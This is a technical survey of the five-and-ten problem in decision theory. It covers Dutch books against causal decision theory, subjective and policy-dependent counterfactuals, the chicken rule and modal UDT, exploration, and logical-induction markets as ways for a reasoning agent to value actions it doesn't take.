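Causal and evidential decision theory have trouble with this demand too. Oesterheld and Conitzer explain that an agent that follows causal decision theory would pay to commit itself to taking one box before the predictor in Newcomb's problem examines it. Afterwards it would take both. When both boxes are transparent, an agent that follows evidential decision theory would likewise pay to commit itself before it sees the contents, but would take both boxes afterwards.

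### The Dutch book argument

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one and that together lose it money whatever happens. Demski argues that a bookie can make a Dutch book against any agent whose counterfactual and conditional expectations differ for an action of positive probability.

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that it will take the ten. Its conditional expectation for the ten is $10, but its counterfactual expectation is $0.

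1. Before the choice, the bookie offers a ticket for 50 cents. If the agent takes the ten, the ticket pays whatever the agent gets from the bill. Otherwise it pays nothing.
2. The agent values the ticket at 0.1 × $10 = $1 and buys it.
3. As the agent chooses a bill, the bookie offers to buy the ticket back for 25 cents.
4. If the agent considers taking the five, the ticket is worthless, so selling looks better. If it considers taking the ten, it expects by its counterfactual reckoning to get $0 from the bill. The ticket again looks worthless, so selling again looks better.
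5. The agent sells, whichever bill it takes, and has lost 25 cents.

The bookie doesn't need to know which bill the agent will take. The argument assumes that the bets don't change the agent's other expectations, and that the agent uses conditional expectations when buying the ticket and counterfactual expectations when selling it. Demski keeps the bets small so they don't affect the main choice.

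*Dutch-Booking CDT* (2019) gives an earlier, simpler version of the argument, based on the Death in Damascus problem. Death has correctly predicted whether the agent will stay in the city or run, and is waiting for it there. An agent that follows causal decision theory picks each option with probability 50% and, while choosing, thinks it has a 50% chance of escaping. A side bet that costs 1 unit of utility and pays 3 if the agent survives therefore looks worth 0.5 × 3 − 1 = +0.5. Immediately after acting, the agent sees that it has no chance of surviving, so it accepts half a unit in return for promising to pay 3 if it survives. The two payments of 3 cancel, and the agent has paid 1 unit and received half a unit, for a net loss of half a unit.

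A commenter doubted that this worked outside Death in Damascus. Suppose an agent chooses between a left path worth 0 and a right path worth −10, and being hit by a cosmic ray subtracts another 1,000. The agent would go right only if a cosmic ray scrambled its choice, so its conditional expectation for the right path is about −1,010. The commenter argued that a bet large enough to tempt the agent to the right would change the problem, because going right would no longer be a sign of a cosmic ray. Demski answered with bets worth about a millionth of a unit, which the agent accepts without changing its path. Bets this small avoid the objection, but −1,010 is still an odd estimate of what would happen if the agent deliberately went right.

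### What can a causal decision theorist reply?

One reply is that an agent that knows how it decides also knows which bill it will take. If it is certain of taking the five, the ticket is worthless to it from the start, so it doesn't buy. Demski accepts this. The amount the bookie can win shrinks to zero as the probability of the action does. But he answers that realistic agents are mostly uncertain what they will do, and that a theory of how agents should choose has to give them good advice too.

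But this is a large concession for the five-and-ten problem, because the agent may be certain that it won't take the ten, and then the Dutch book puts no constraint on V(ten).

Another reply concerns the source of the 10%. If a random device sometimes overrides the agent's choice, the agent may intend to take the five and sell the ticket, but end up taking the ten and still holding the ticket. The ticket then pays, so the loss isn't certain. Demski answers that the theory still *recommends* selling at a loss, even if the device occasionally stops the agent from doing so.

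In *A dutch book against CDT?*, Schwarz defends causal decision theory against a similar argument by the philosopher Arif Ahmed. Pressing a button costs $1 if a predictor foresaw it and pays $1 if the predictor didn't. Afterwards the agent can bet that the prediction was right, which wins $0.50 or loses $1.50. An agent that presses and bets loses $0.50 either way, and causal decision theory seems to require this if the agent thinks the predictor probably expected it to press. Schwarz replies that the agent shouldn't still hold this belief after deliberating. As the agent comes to favour leaving the button alone, it becomes confident that the predictor foresaw this. It should settle on the best stable choice, which is to leave the button alone and bet, for an expected gain of $0.50.

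That works because the problem has a good stable choice. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a problem without one. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer can take one or neither. The seller has put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. Since she predicted at most one purchase, at least one box contains money, so the buyer must think that one of them has at least a 50% chance of containing $3. That makes the box worth at least $1.50 to him, and under causal decision theory he should buy it. But the box he buys contains money only 25% of the time, so he loses 25 cents on average.

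An extra offer the day before makes the loss certain. For 20 cents, the seller will go away. A buyer who knows he will follow causal decision theory the next day pays, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

Schwarz's remedy doesn't directly apply here. If the buyer is about to take one box, the other looks better, and if he is about to take neither, both look good. He could toss a coin, but the seller could leave both boxes empty whenever she predicts a coin toss. Oesterheld and Conitzer think a causal decision theorist could avoid the loss by using several probability distributions at once and judging each box by the worst of them, though they regard this as a substantial change to the theory.

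In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow holds that some supposed problems for causal decision theory are really problems for theories of subjunctive supposition, which describe what to imagine when one supposes that something were so. The five-and-ten problem seems to be one of these. Causal and evidential decision theorists both want the ten dollars, and the difficulty is deciding what to suppose about the bill one leaves behind.

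### Which demands pull against each other?

The clearest conflict is between requiring V to respect what the agent proves and requiring V to give every action a value. Suppose the agent proves in PA that it won't take the ten. PA then proves "if I take the ten, I get u" for every number u, so V(ten) would have to equal every number at once. Either the agent must avoid proving that it won't take an action, or V must ignore some of what the agent proves.

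Respect for proof also conflicts with success in fair problems, as A shows by taking the five. Requiring agreement with conditional expectations makes this conflict harder to avoid. If the ten has positive probability and the agent proves that taking it yields nothing, the ratio formula gives a conditional expectation of 0. An account that must match conditional expectations must therefore also follow the proof. Demski takes the Troll Bridge problem, covered in a later section, to show that this combination can fail badly.

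Learnability and stability conflict if the agent learns by forced experiment. Such an agent sometimes takes an action it believes is worse, so by its own estimates it may do better to delete the rule that forces the experiments. Demski prefers experiments that the agent itself thinks are worthwhile. An agent that experiments this way avoids the conflict but learns less.

### Counterfactuals as subjective beliefs

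Demski responds to these conflicts by giving up the search for a correct procedure that every agent could use to work out what would follow from its untaken actions. He credits this approach to a colleague, Sam Eisenstat, and compares it with probability theory. The people who worked out the axioms of probability treated the question of which beliefs are right in each situation as subjective and required only coherence, for example that the probabilities of P and not-P add up to 1. On the subjective view, rational counterfactual beliefs likewise have to satisfy a few constraints and are otherwise up to the agent.

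The most permissive theory has little more than the axiom C(A|B) & B → A. An agent that accepts it can prove that it will take the five and still believe that it would get $10 by taking the ten, so the Löbian argument does not force its choice. But the theory also allows an agent to believe that it would get nothing from the ten, and only experience separates the two agents.

Demski thinks the permissive theory is wrong, because of the Dutch book and because it can prevent an agent from learning. He imagines a repeated Newcomb problem in which the small box always holds $1, and the big box holds $10 only if a perfect predictor expects the agent to take just the big box. Let p be the agent's probability of doing so. Under one hypothesis, the contents don't depend on the agent's choice, so taking just the big box is worth 10p dollars and taking both is worth 1 + 10p. Under a rival hypothesis,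 taking just the big box is worth $10 and taking both is worth $1.

Suppose the agent takes one box and gets $10, as the rival predicted. If the agent mostly believes the first hypothesis, it now concludes that it would have got $11 by taking both. Nothing ever tests that conclusion, and the agent counts any bet on $1 for taking both as lost. The first hypothesis might dominate forever, though Demski isn't sure of this and lists it as something to check.

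Bets that are called off when their condition is false would work better. If the agent takes one box, bets about taking both are refunded and only bets about the actual choice count, and the rival hypothesis wins those. Demski therefore wants counterfactual expectations that come to agree with conditional expectations through experience, without the agent calculating one from the other. The two could then differ in a hypothetical case, such as when the agent has proved something terrible about an action. When he wrote the post, he thought this would satisfy nearly everything he wanted, but he had not yet constructed an example.

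### Taylor's two alternatives

Jessica Taylor, in *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* (2020), tries to avoid impossible suppositions. Her example is a robot that reads its own source code, feels free to do either X or Y, and does X. Later it simulates the code and finds that the code outputs X. A world in which this code outputs Y is therefore incoherent, and she doubts that anybody can reason about such a world for long without reaching a contradiction.

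Taylor's first alternative is counterfactual nonrealism, on which there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had acted differently. Before it acts, the robot is uncertain what it will do, so it can look for material conditionals of the form "if I do this, I will get at least that" and choose the action with the best guarantee. Once it knows what it did, all the conditionals about other actions are trivially true and no longer useful. She sees two problems. An observer who can already predict the robot's action will judge these conditionals differently, which makes it hard for one agent to assess another's choice. Spurious counterfactuals also remain, because the robot may become sure of its action too early and then act on that certainty.

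Taylor prefers the second alternative, policy-dependent source code. A policy specifies an action for every history of observations, and one piece of code can't produce two policies. If the robot had done Y, its code would have been different, and it would have seen different code when it looked, so that world is coherent. In the five-and-ten problem, a proof that the agent's actual code returns 5 then doesn't contradict the supposition that the agent takes the ten, since under that supposition the agent is running different code. Taylor concludes that the agent doesn't need the chicken rule.

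Demski objected that the supposition changes too much. An agent that has chosen between two paths many times, and has always found $10 on the left, has to evaluate the right path by considering a version of itself that goes right despite all this experience. The most plausible world containing such an agent might be very unlike ours, and the right path might pay $100 there. Demski suggested that the agent might never learn to go left more than about 90% of the time, because sooner or later some richer world would contain an agent programmed to make an exception at just that point. He admitted that he was guessing how such an agent would reason.

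Taylor agreed that strange worlds were a problem, but thought the alternative was stranger. If an agent goes right, she argued, it is easier to believe that the agent doesn't purely maximise money than that maximising money means going right. She didn't claim to have a finished theory, but she thought logical incoherence was a standing obstacle to ever finishing the rival one. Demski said he found the idea more plausible than he had at first, though he still expected it to fail in the way he had described.

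*Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* also requires coherent worlds but changes less. The agent sets aside what it knows about itself, including that it maximises money, and keeps only the fact that it takes the five with some probability p and the ten otherwise. Every value of p is then consistent with its remaining beliefs, and it can see that p = 0 earns the most. This is easy with two bills because nothing else in the problem depends on what the agent forgets. In general, someone has to specify which facts to erase, and the post treats that as the real problem in logical counterfactuals. It describes the chicken rule as a trick for acting as if one had forgotten these facts without forgetting them.

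## Does it help to forbid the agent from proving what it will do?

Forbidding these proofs helps in the five-and-ten problem. Under Slepnev and Nesov's chicken rule, if an agent proves it will not take an action, it immediately takes that action. A proof of only a few lines shows that an agent following this rule takes the ten. The agent can still read all of its own source code, but a proof that it won't take some action would have a false conclusion, so a sound system can't contain one.

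Nesov worked out the rule in April 2011, phrasing it as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". In December he noticed that it gives a much neater result for an agent with an oracle. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* presents that result and calls the rule "playing chicken with the universe", after the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

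### The agent of 2011

The agent has three steps. S is a formal system such as PA.

```
A():  1. for each action a:
             if S proves A() ≠ a, return a
      2. for each action a:
             find a payoff u such that S proves A() = a → U() = u
             (if there is none for some action, give up)
      3. return the action with the highest u
```

A halting oracle is a black box that determines, for any program, whether the program ever stops. A uses it only to find out what S can prove. A asks whether a program that searches S's proofs until it finds one of a given sentence would ever stop. If it would, S can prove the sentence.

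No ordinary program can implement such an oracle. Slepnev and Nesov assume one because step 1 normally has to establish that there is *no* proof of A() ≠ 10, and an agent that checks infinitely many proofs one by one never finishes. Slepnev's 2010 agent instead searched only proofs up to a length limit. He disliked the limit because nothing in the universe program determines what it should be.

One reader doubted that a halting oracle could work on programs that call the oracle, as A does. Slepnev replied that A uses it only on proof searches, which don't call the oracle. The sentences those searches try to prove mention A, so S must include some assumption about the oracle, but the proof seems to need only that the oracle always returns the same answer for the same input.

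### Why it takes the ten

*Lemma 1.* S proves "if A returns 10, U returns 10" and "if A returns 5, U returns 5". Both follow from U's code alone.

*Lemma 2.* If S is sound, it proves no other payoff for either action. Suppose it proved "if A returns 10, U returns 0". Together with Lemma 1, this would make U return both 0 and 10 whenever A returns 10, so S would prove A() ≠ 10. Step 1 would then return an action that S had proved A would not return, contradicting the soundness of S. The same argument works for the five.

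Step 1 never returns anything, for the same reason. So A reaches step 2, finds a payoff of 10 for the ten and 5 for the five, and takes the ten.

The Löbian argument of the second section breaks down where A finds a proof of P, the statement that taking the ten yields nothing. If the new agent checks the ten first in step 1, it would then return 10 instead of 5, and P would be false. PA can't derive □P → P from this code, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

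The proof hardly depends on the choice being between a $5 and a $10 bill. In Slepnev's program for Newcomb's problem, the payoffs that follow from the code are $1,000,000 for one box and $1,000 for both. If S also proved that one box pays $42, S could prove from the conflicting payoffs that the agent doesn't take one box, and the agent would then take one box. The agent therefore finds only the two correct payoffs and takes one box. A reader asked why anyone needs a proof when a program that always returns "one box" also solves Newcomb's problem. The answer was that the same A also works in many other universes, including a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself.

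It also works when the universe is rewritten. The universe W of the last section pays 1,000 if A returns 5, and has the same output as U if A returns 10. With the chicken rule, the agent can't prove that U and W have equal outputs, because such a proof in S would imply that A doesn't return 5. And because the oracle can find proofs of any length, making U more complicated no longer affects which payoff the agent finds.

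### A threat that the agent never carries out

When S is sound, step 1 never takes effect. But deleting it could still change the agent's choice, because what S can prove about A depends on all of A's code, including steps that never take effect.

This gives the supposition "A returns 5" definite consequences even though A returns 10. S can't refute the supposition, so adding it to S as an axiom produces a consistent theory in which U returns 5. One commenter first thought this solved the long-standing problem of counterfactuals, then decided it was less interesting. Replacing A with an equivalent program that S can't analyse would have the same effect. But that requires first finding every copy of A in the world, and anyone who can do that has already solved the problem.

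Only a proof in S triggers the rule. Our proof that A takes the ten, and so doesn't take the five, isn't in S because it assumes that S is sound, which S can't prove. This answers another reader, who suspected a paradox in which the rule would make A take the five. If S is PA, our proof is probably valid in standard set theory, which is much stronger. An agent that used set theory as its S would also take the ten, and showing this would require assuming that set theory is sound.

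The consistency of S isn't enough to keep the rule from being set off. Slepnev originally wrote that setting off the rule would make S inconsistent, but a reader corrected him, and the discussion under the post includes a proof that some consistent systems do set it off. One such system is the example from the first section, PA plus the false axiom that PA proves a contradiction, if the agent checks the ten first.

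1. This S proves that S is inconsistent, so it proves that every sentence has a proof in S, including A() ≠ 10.
2. By step 1 of A's code, S concludes that A returns 10, and therefore that A() ≠ 5.
3. S does not prove A() ≠ 10, because it is consistent and has just proved the opposite.
4. So the agent passes over the ten in step 1, finds the proof of A() ≠ 5, and takes the five.

### Trying the best outcome first

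The later version does without an explicit chicken rule. It uses provability logic, a small logic with a symbol □ for "PA proves that". Slepnev, posting as cousin_it (2017), in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, has the agent consider every provable sentence of the form "if I do this, that happens" and act on the one with the best outcome. People were already discussing the post in November 2014. The resulting agent is known as modal UDT, and *Third-person counterfactuals* writes it as a loop:

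```
for each outcome, from best to worst:
    for each action:
        if PA proves "if I take this action, I get this outcome",
            take this action
take some default action
```

With the two bills, the agent first looks for an action that provably pays 10, and U's code supplies a proof that taking the ten does. If the agent acted on a proof that taking the five pays 10, it would get 5, and PA would have proved something false. This can't happen if PA is sound, so the agent takes the ten. In general, if PA is sound, the agent gets the outcome it has proved for the action it takes. If each action's real outcome is also provable, the agent never gets less than the best of these outcomes.

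A spurious proof that the ten pays nothing does no harm here, because the agent first finds the proof that it pays 10. The 2011 agent looked for only one payoff per action, so it needed the chicken rule to ensure that a low spurious payoff couldn't displace the real one. Fallenstein gave this explanation after Slepnev said he could no longer remember why they had needed the rule. Fallenstein guessed that the other formulation just hadn't been obvious at the time.

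Demski pointed out that the rule is still there implicitly. If the agent proves that it won't take some action, it can also prove that the action leads to the best outcome, since anything follows from a false premise. This gives it a reason to take the action. If the agent checks the five before the ten, "If I take the five, I get 10" is provable exactly when "I don't take the five" is provable, so the agent takes the five if and only if PA proves that it doesn't.

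If it checks the ten first, PA can prove what it will do. *From halting oracles to modal logic* works through a universe of this kind. Write t for "the agent takes the ten". U pays 10 exactly when t is true, and the agent takes the ten exactly when it can prove "if t, U pays 10". So

t ↔ □(t → t).

The sentence t → t is trivially provable, and PA can verify this, so PA proves t. PA therefore proves that the agent won't take the five, and hence that taking the five would yield 10. Fallenstein used an example like this to correct Slepnev's initial claim that such an agent never proves spurious counterfactuals. It may prove some, but only if it gets the best possible outcome anyway. So we don't always need to keep the agent from proving what it will do, provided that a low estimate of an action can't override a higher one.

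Translating the agent into logic also lets a programmer calculate, without an oracle, what the agent with the oracle would do. Whenever an agent's definition refers to its own choice only inside □, a theorem of provability logic guarantees an equivalent sentence with no self-reference, and a computer can find that sentence and determine whether it is true. This works when there are finitely many actions and outcomes.

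*Third-person counterfactuals* shows that modal UDT chooses optimally whenever PA assigns exactly one outcome to each action. But "optimally" here means relative to the outcomes PA assigns, and a later section describes problems in which those assignments are misleading.

### Can it be done without an oracle?

An agent that looks only for guarantees needs neither an oracle nor a chicken rule. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* describes an agent that spends a limited time searching for proofs of "if I do a, I get at least u", then takes the action with the highest u. If the time limit is long enough, the agent proves that taking the ten yields at least 10, so whichever action it chooses has a proven guarantee of at least 10. If the proof system is sound, that guarantee is true, and the agent must take the ten because no other action yields that much.

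This is close to Slepnev's 2010 agent and has the same arbitrary limit. A participant in a 2013 discussion suggested replacing the limit with a more powerful oracle that could survey all provable guarantees at once, with the agent returning an error if there was no highest one. This fails because the agent would always return an error. If PA proved that the agent returns an error, it would also prove that the agent takes no action, so every guarantee would be provable for every action. There would then be no highest guarantee, and the agent would return an error. PA can carry out this argument, so by Löb's theorem it proves that the agent returns an error, and the agent does.

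In 2023 another LessWrong contributor independently rediscovered the chicken rule, in a form that an ordinary computer can run. For each action, the agent searches PA's proofs in order of length until it finds one that gives the action's payoff. If it first finds a proof that it won't take the action, it takes that action. If the shortest proof of a payoff for the ten has n characters, then no proof of n characters or fewer can show that the agent doesn't take the ten. Otherwise the agent would find that proof and take the ten after a finite search. PA could check the search and prove that the agent takes the ten, which would make PA inconsistent. The argument therefore only needs PA to be consistent here.

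The guarantee is weaker than Lemma 2. It excludes any spurious payoff whose proof first shows that the agent won't take the action, but not one that has a shorter proof. The contributor suggested extending the search for refutations by, say, 100 characters. To exclude every spurious payoff, the search would have to cover proofs long enough to combine the spurious proof with the genuine one, and the agent doesn't know in advance how long the genuine one is.

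Nesov commented that the rule dated from 2011 and that the version in provability logic doesn't need it. Nesov also said that the result holds without an oracle, using a form of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. The contributor hadn't known about the earlier work but had thought the oracle was a bit of a cheat. The 2023 version mainly adds an explicit comparison of proof lengths.

### Two agents that check in different orders

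The 2011 post doesn't specify the order in which step 1 checks the actions. The order makes no difference with two bills and a sound S, but in March 2013 a LessWrong member showed that it can matter when the agent faces another agent.

The example is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players cooperates or defects. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. If both make the same choice, each gets something in between. Two agents follow the 2011 rules and differ only in that one checks defection first in step 1 and the other checks cooperation first. Each cooperates with an exact copy of itself, but when the two play each other, the defection-first agent breaks down.

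The proof uses models of PA, which are structures in which PA's axioms hold. Whatever PA proves is true in every model. The ordinary whole numbers are one model. Gödel's theorem implies that "PA proves a contradiction" is true in some others. These models contain extra elements larger than every ordinary number, and one of these elements counts as the code of a proof of a contradiction.

1. In a model of this kind, every sentence counts as provable, so each agent takes whichever action it checks first. One defects and gets 5, and the other cooperates and gets 0.
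2. PA therefore can't prove that defecting pays the defection-first agent anything other than 5, or that cooperating pays the other agent anything other than 0.
3. Suppose the defection-first agent finds a provable payoff for both actions. Its payoff for defecting must be 5, the highest there is, so it defects. Since PA is sound, it really gets 5, which means that the other agent cooperates.
4. But the other agent can prove at most a payoff of 0 for cooperating, and defecting always pays more than that, so it doesn't cooperate.
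5. The supposition is false. The defection-first agent lacks a provable payoff for some action and gives up.

One reply proposed that the agent go through PA's theorems in some order and act on the first one that rules out an action, instead of checking one action at a time. The objector answered that this helps only if PA can prove that the two agents' orders lead them to the same action. The agent's choice will always depend on what happens in these odd models, because PA can't prove anything that is false in one of them. Slepnev replied that he had claimed the result only for identical agents. He also wasn't sure that an agent should cooperate with a slightly modified copy when it can't prove that the copy will cooperate too. He thought the theory was essentially about a single player, and that extending it to several probably needed some big new idea.

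When the 2011 agent values the five, it is in effect reasoning about the odd models. In the ordinary whole numbers, it takes the ten. It takes the five only in models where "PA proves that A doesn't take the five" is true, because step 1 then makes it do so. "If I take the five, I get 5" is true in all of these models, so the agent values the five correctly. But they are a strange basis for an ordinary choice, and if a payoff depended on what PA can prove about the agent, relying on them could give the wrong answer.

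### What the rule costs

Benson-Tilsen objects that the agent seems to be "deliberately sabotaging its own self-knowledge". An agent planning around its later choices may need to predict them, and the 2011 agent can't use S to do that. He also proved that, within one class of proof-searching agents, only a form of this strategy guarantees the best result, so this limitation may be hard to avoid.

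The rule is also risky for an agent with other sources of information about itself. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* describes an agent that pictures a number if and only if it is about to choose it, so a brain scan can reveal its choice. If such an agent followed the chicken rule and accepted the scan as proof, then on seeing that it was about to take the ten, it would conclude that it wouldn't take the five, and the rule would make it take the five. The 2023 contributor jokingly offered a version of the rule for people, and warned that anyone who followed it and thought "I would never scream in public right now" would have to scream. A sound proof system never puts the agent in this position, but fallible reasoning could, and the actions a sensible agent rules out most confidently are often the worst ones.

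This may also give the agent a reason to delete the rule, a possibility Benson-Tilsen leaves open. The agent can't prove in S that the rule will never take effect, since that would amount to proving S consistent. If it did, the rule would make the agent take an action regardless of its payoff. An agent that doesn't understand how the rule protects its reasoning could easily see only that danger.

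Finally, the rule has no clean equivalent for an agent that reasons with probabilities. Demski notes that such an agent would benefit from one, because it can't calculate a conditional expectation for an action of probability zero. The obvious version is for the agent to immediately take any action to which it assigns probability zero. Benson-Tilsen considers this version in a framework developed by Paul Christiano and colleagues, in which the agent assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. He says the rule may only give the action an infinitesimal probability there, meaning one above zero but smaller than every positive real number. The more common substitute is exploration, in which the agent takes each action with some small but not infinitesimal probability.

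## Does uncertainty or experiment fix the estimates?

A common reply to the five-and-ten problem is that a real agent is never certain what it will do. Even if it knows its source code, it can't know everything about the hardware that runs the code. The probability that it takes the ten is then a small positive number instead of 0, so the conditional expectation is defined and the agent can compare the bills. This removes the division by zero, but the estimated value of taking the ten may still be far from $10.

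The original argument can hold almost unchanged when the agent is uncertain about the world. Demski and Garrabrant consider an agent that is 95% sure it is in a five-and-ten problem, and point out that the usual trouble can occur within that 95%. Suppose the agent has proved that it would get nothing by taking the ten in a five-and-ten problem, and suppose both bills are worth their face value in the other 5% of cases. The agent values the ten at 0.95 × $0 + 0.05 × $10 = $0.50 and the five at $5, so it takes the five, as the Löbian argument requires. The other cases would change its decision only if the ten were worth over $95 more than the five in them.

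### The cosmic ray

Uncertainty about hardware causes a different difficulty. In an example that Demski and Garrabrant credit to Rob Bensinger, an agent is confident that it almost always takes the left of two paths. A cosmic ray might damage its circuits and send it right, but the damage would cause many other problems too. The agent therefore expects going right to turn out badly, so it goes left.

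Some made-up numbers show what happens. The left path pays $5. The right path pays $10 to a healthy agent and nothing to a damaged one. Damage has probability 0.001, and it is the only thing that ever sends the agent right. The conditional expectation of going right is then

(0 × $10 + 0.001 × $0) / 0.001 = $0,

where the first 0 is the probability that a healthy agent goes right. So the agent goes left and gets $5, although the right path would have paid it $10. Its beliefs are accurate, because every agent like it that goes right really is damaged and really gets nothing. More data of the same kind would only confirm the estimate.

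Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, had already described an agent that takes its best action only if cosmic rays hit it. When the agent evaluates this action, it assumes it has been hit and would pay a significant sum to have itself reset, so the action looks worse than it is. They concluded that undefined probabilities aren't the main problem. An agent that conditions on an action also assumes whatever would cause it to act that way, even if that cause has nothing to do with what the action achieves.

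It doesn't help for the agent to test its circuits first and then condition on being healthy, because a healthy agent never goes right in this example, so the agent is again dividing by zero. Causal decision theory does better because it ignores the link between damage and the choice of path, which makes going right worth 0.999 × $10 = $9.99. But it requires a causal model in which the agent's action is a single separate item, and Soares and Fallenstein say it isn't obvious how to construct one when the action comes from a collection of transistors.

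One commenter on *Dutch-Booking CDT* defended evidential decision theory by blaming the agent's model of the world. In the case discussed there, the agent was very confident that it would go left and then went right, so its beliefs were already unsound. That defence doesn't help here, since the agent expects to go left and does.

### Trying each action at random

Exploration changes which agents go right. Suppose the agent picks a path at random in 1% of rounds, so that it explores the right path in 0.5% of them. Ignoring the tiny chance of damage in the same round, the conditional expectation of going right becomes

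(0.005 × $10 + 0.001 × $0) / (0.005 + 0.001) ≈ $8.33.

This is more than $5, so the agent starts going right in ordinary rounds too. Its estimate then rises to about $9.99, because damage now precedes only about one in a thousand of its trips to the right.

If the agent explores in 0.2% of rounds, going right looks worth $5, and at any lower rate the agent stays on the left. In *Dutch-Booking CDT*, Demski gave the cosmic ray a probability of one in a million and exploration a probability of one in a billion. With those probabilities and the payoffs used here, going right would look worth about one cent.

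An agent that already knows the payoffs can calculate the $8.33 before its first choice. An agent that has to learn them needs many rounds, because in 1,000 rounds it can expect only about five healthy trips to the right and one damaged one. Demski and Garrabrant say that exploration can eventually teach such an agent realistic counterfactuals if it plays similar games often enough and its hypotheses can represent the world well enough. Their claim doesn't cover an agent that has to learn the payoffs but chooses only once.

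Exploration works only if the agent can't tell when it is about to explore. Suppose it explores in every hundredth round and knows this. It learns that the right path pays $10 in those rounds. But its only evidence about the right path in the other 99 rounds still comes from damaged agents, so it keeps taking the left path in them. The logical version of the problem also returns, because the Löbian argument can still go through in a round where the agent can prove that it won't explore.

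Demski and Garrabrant suggest having an agent take a different action when it is too sure of what it will do. With a threshold of 1%, an agent that thought it had less than a 1% chance of taking the ten would take it, so it couldn't keep assigning such low probabilities and be accurate. This is the chicken rule from the last section, except that a low probability triggers it instead of a proof.

In the path example, once the agent has learned to go right, its random trips to the left cost it an average of only 2.5 cents a round (0.005 × $5). But if one of the two actions were pressing Demski's destroy-the-world button, an agent exploring at this rate would have less than a 1% chance of avoiding it for 1,000 rounds, so the no-traps assumption applies here too.

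### A random theft and a habitual one

Exploration shows an agent what happens when it does something unpredictably, but doing the same thing routinely may have different results. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent applying for a job as a security guard in a world where everyone explores. The interviewer wants someone with too much integrity to steal, even if they thought they could get away with it. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the agent's source code.

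Stealing might turn out well for an agent that does it only as a random experiment, because the interviewer may be unable to predict the theft or may see no point in punishing a one-off anomaly. If the agent learns from such thefts, it will overestimate the value of stealing habitually, which is clearly a bad idea because the interviewer will notice the habit and think the agent untrustworthy.

The same thing can happen with the two bills. Suppose the agent gets the bill it takes, plus a bonus of $100 times the probability that a predictor gave to its taking the five. The predictor knows only what the agent knows, so it can't tell when the agent will explore. With exploration in 1% of rounds, the payoffs are:

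| Agent's habit | Predictor's probability for the five | Payoff for the five | Payoff for the ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Takes the five | 99.5% | $104.50 | $109.50 |
| Takes the ten | 0.5% | $5.50 | $10.50 |

The agent finds that the ten pays $5 more than the five, whichever bill it habitually takes. It therefore settles on the ten and usually gets $10.50, though it would usually have gotten $104.50 if it had made a habit of taking the five.

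In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski says a learning theorem for his permissive theory would probably have to exclude Newcomb-like problems as well as traps. In a Newcomb-like problem, the reward for an action depends on what the agent actually does, and experiments alone can't distinguish between hypotheses of this kind. Exploration also fails in the Troll Bridge problem, which the next section covers.

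### Markets in logical claims

Exploration forces an agent to be uncertain about its action. An agent with limited computing power is uncertain anyway, because it hasn't worked out everything that follows from its code. A theory that drops the assumption of logical omniscience might use this uncertainty instead of artificial randomness.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, treat the beliefs of such a reasoner as prices in a market. Each logical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner that gives a sentence a probability of 50% buys and sells its shares at 50 cents. The reasoner revises its prices daily, and it is a logical inductor if, very roughly, no trader with a reasonably fast strategy and a limit on its losses can make unlimited profits by trading with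 it.

The distant binary digits of π show why this demand is sensible. Suppose no fast program can predict them better than chance, but the market keeps pricing "this digit is 1" at 70 cents. A trader could keep selling those shares and make an average of about 20 cents on each, without limit. A logical inductor's prices for such digits must therefore approach 50 cents, even though each digit is already a mathematical fact.

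*Logical Induction* (2016) proves that an ordinary computer program can meet this criterion. For any trader, one can find prices at which it makes no trades. The program combines the traders into a single "supertrader", adding more of them each day, and always sets prices at which the supertrader makes no trades.

An agent can choose between the bills each day by looking up the market's conditional expectation for each and taking the bill with the higher expectation. This doesn't guarantee that it will learn to take the ten. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, note that maximising expected utility with such probabilities fails because counterfactual claims are difficult to make, and they credit Garrabrant with pointing this out.

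This can fail if one trader starts with most of the money in the market, enough to set the prices. The trader bets that the agent will get $5 if it takes the five, and that it will get nothing if it takes the ten. A bet is called off if its condition turns out false. The agent sees prices of $5 for the five and about $0 for the ten, so it takes the five. The first bet is correct and the second is called off, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same the next day. Nobody can profit by betting against the trader on the ten, because those bets never pay out.

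So there is a logical inductor that leads the agent to take the five indefinitely. One with a different distribution of wealth might do better, but the criterion allows this one, so meeting the criterion doesn't ensure that the agent takes the ten. Called-off bets helped the better hypothesis to win in Demski's repeated Newcomb problem, but here they protect a false claim about the ten.

If the agent explores, the bets on the ten sometimes pay out, the rich trader loses its money, and the agent learns to take the ten except when exploring. Another repair is to make the market give probability 1 to anything already proved. "If A returns 10, U returns 10" has a short proof, so the market can no longer value the ten at nothing while giving a positive probability to the agent taking it. This works for the two bills, but it doesn't help when the agent can't prove what its actions return and has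 to generalise from experience, which is the kind of case logical induction is meant for.

Even with exploration, the guarantee holds only in the long run. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), the theory provides no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task. Any single probability estimate may be far off on a given day, so an agent that faces the choice between the two bills only once can't count on getting the ten. Exploration also brings back the assumption that no action is an irreversible disaster.

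### Hypotheses that promise rewards

Oesterheld and colleagues don't think a theory should require rational agents to randomise. Their theory avoids the difficulty by leaving the rewards of untaken actions undefined, whereas standard theories of repeated choice specify them. The agent faces a sequence of decision problems. In each one it picks an option, estimates that option's reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1.

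The agent considers a list of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within some time limit. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. Oesterheld and colleagues call an agent a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than the rewards it gets.
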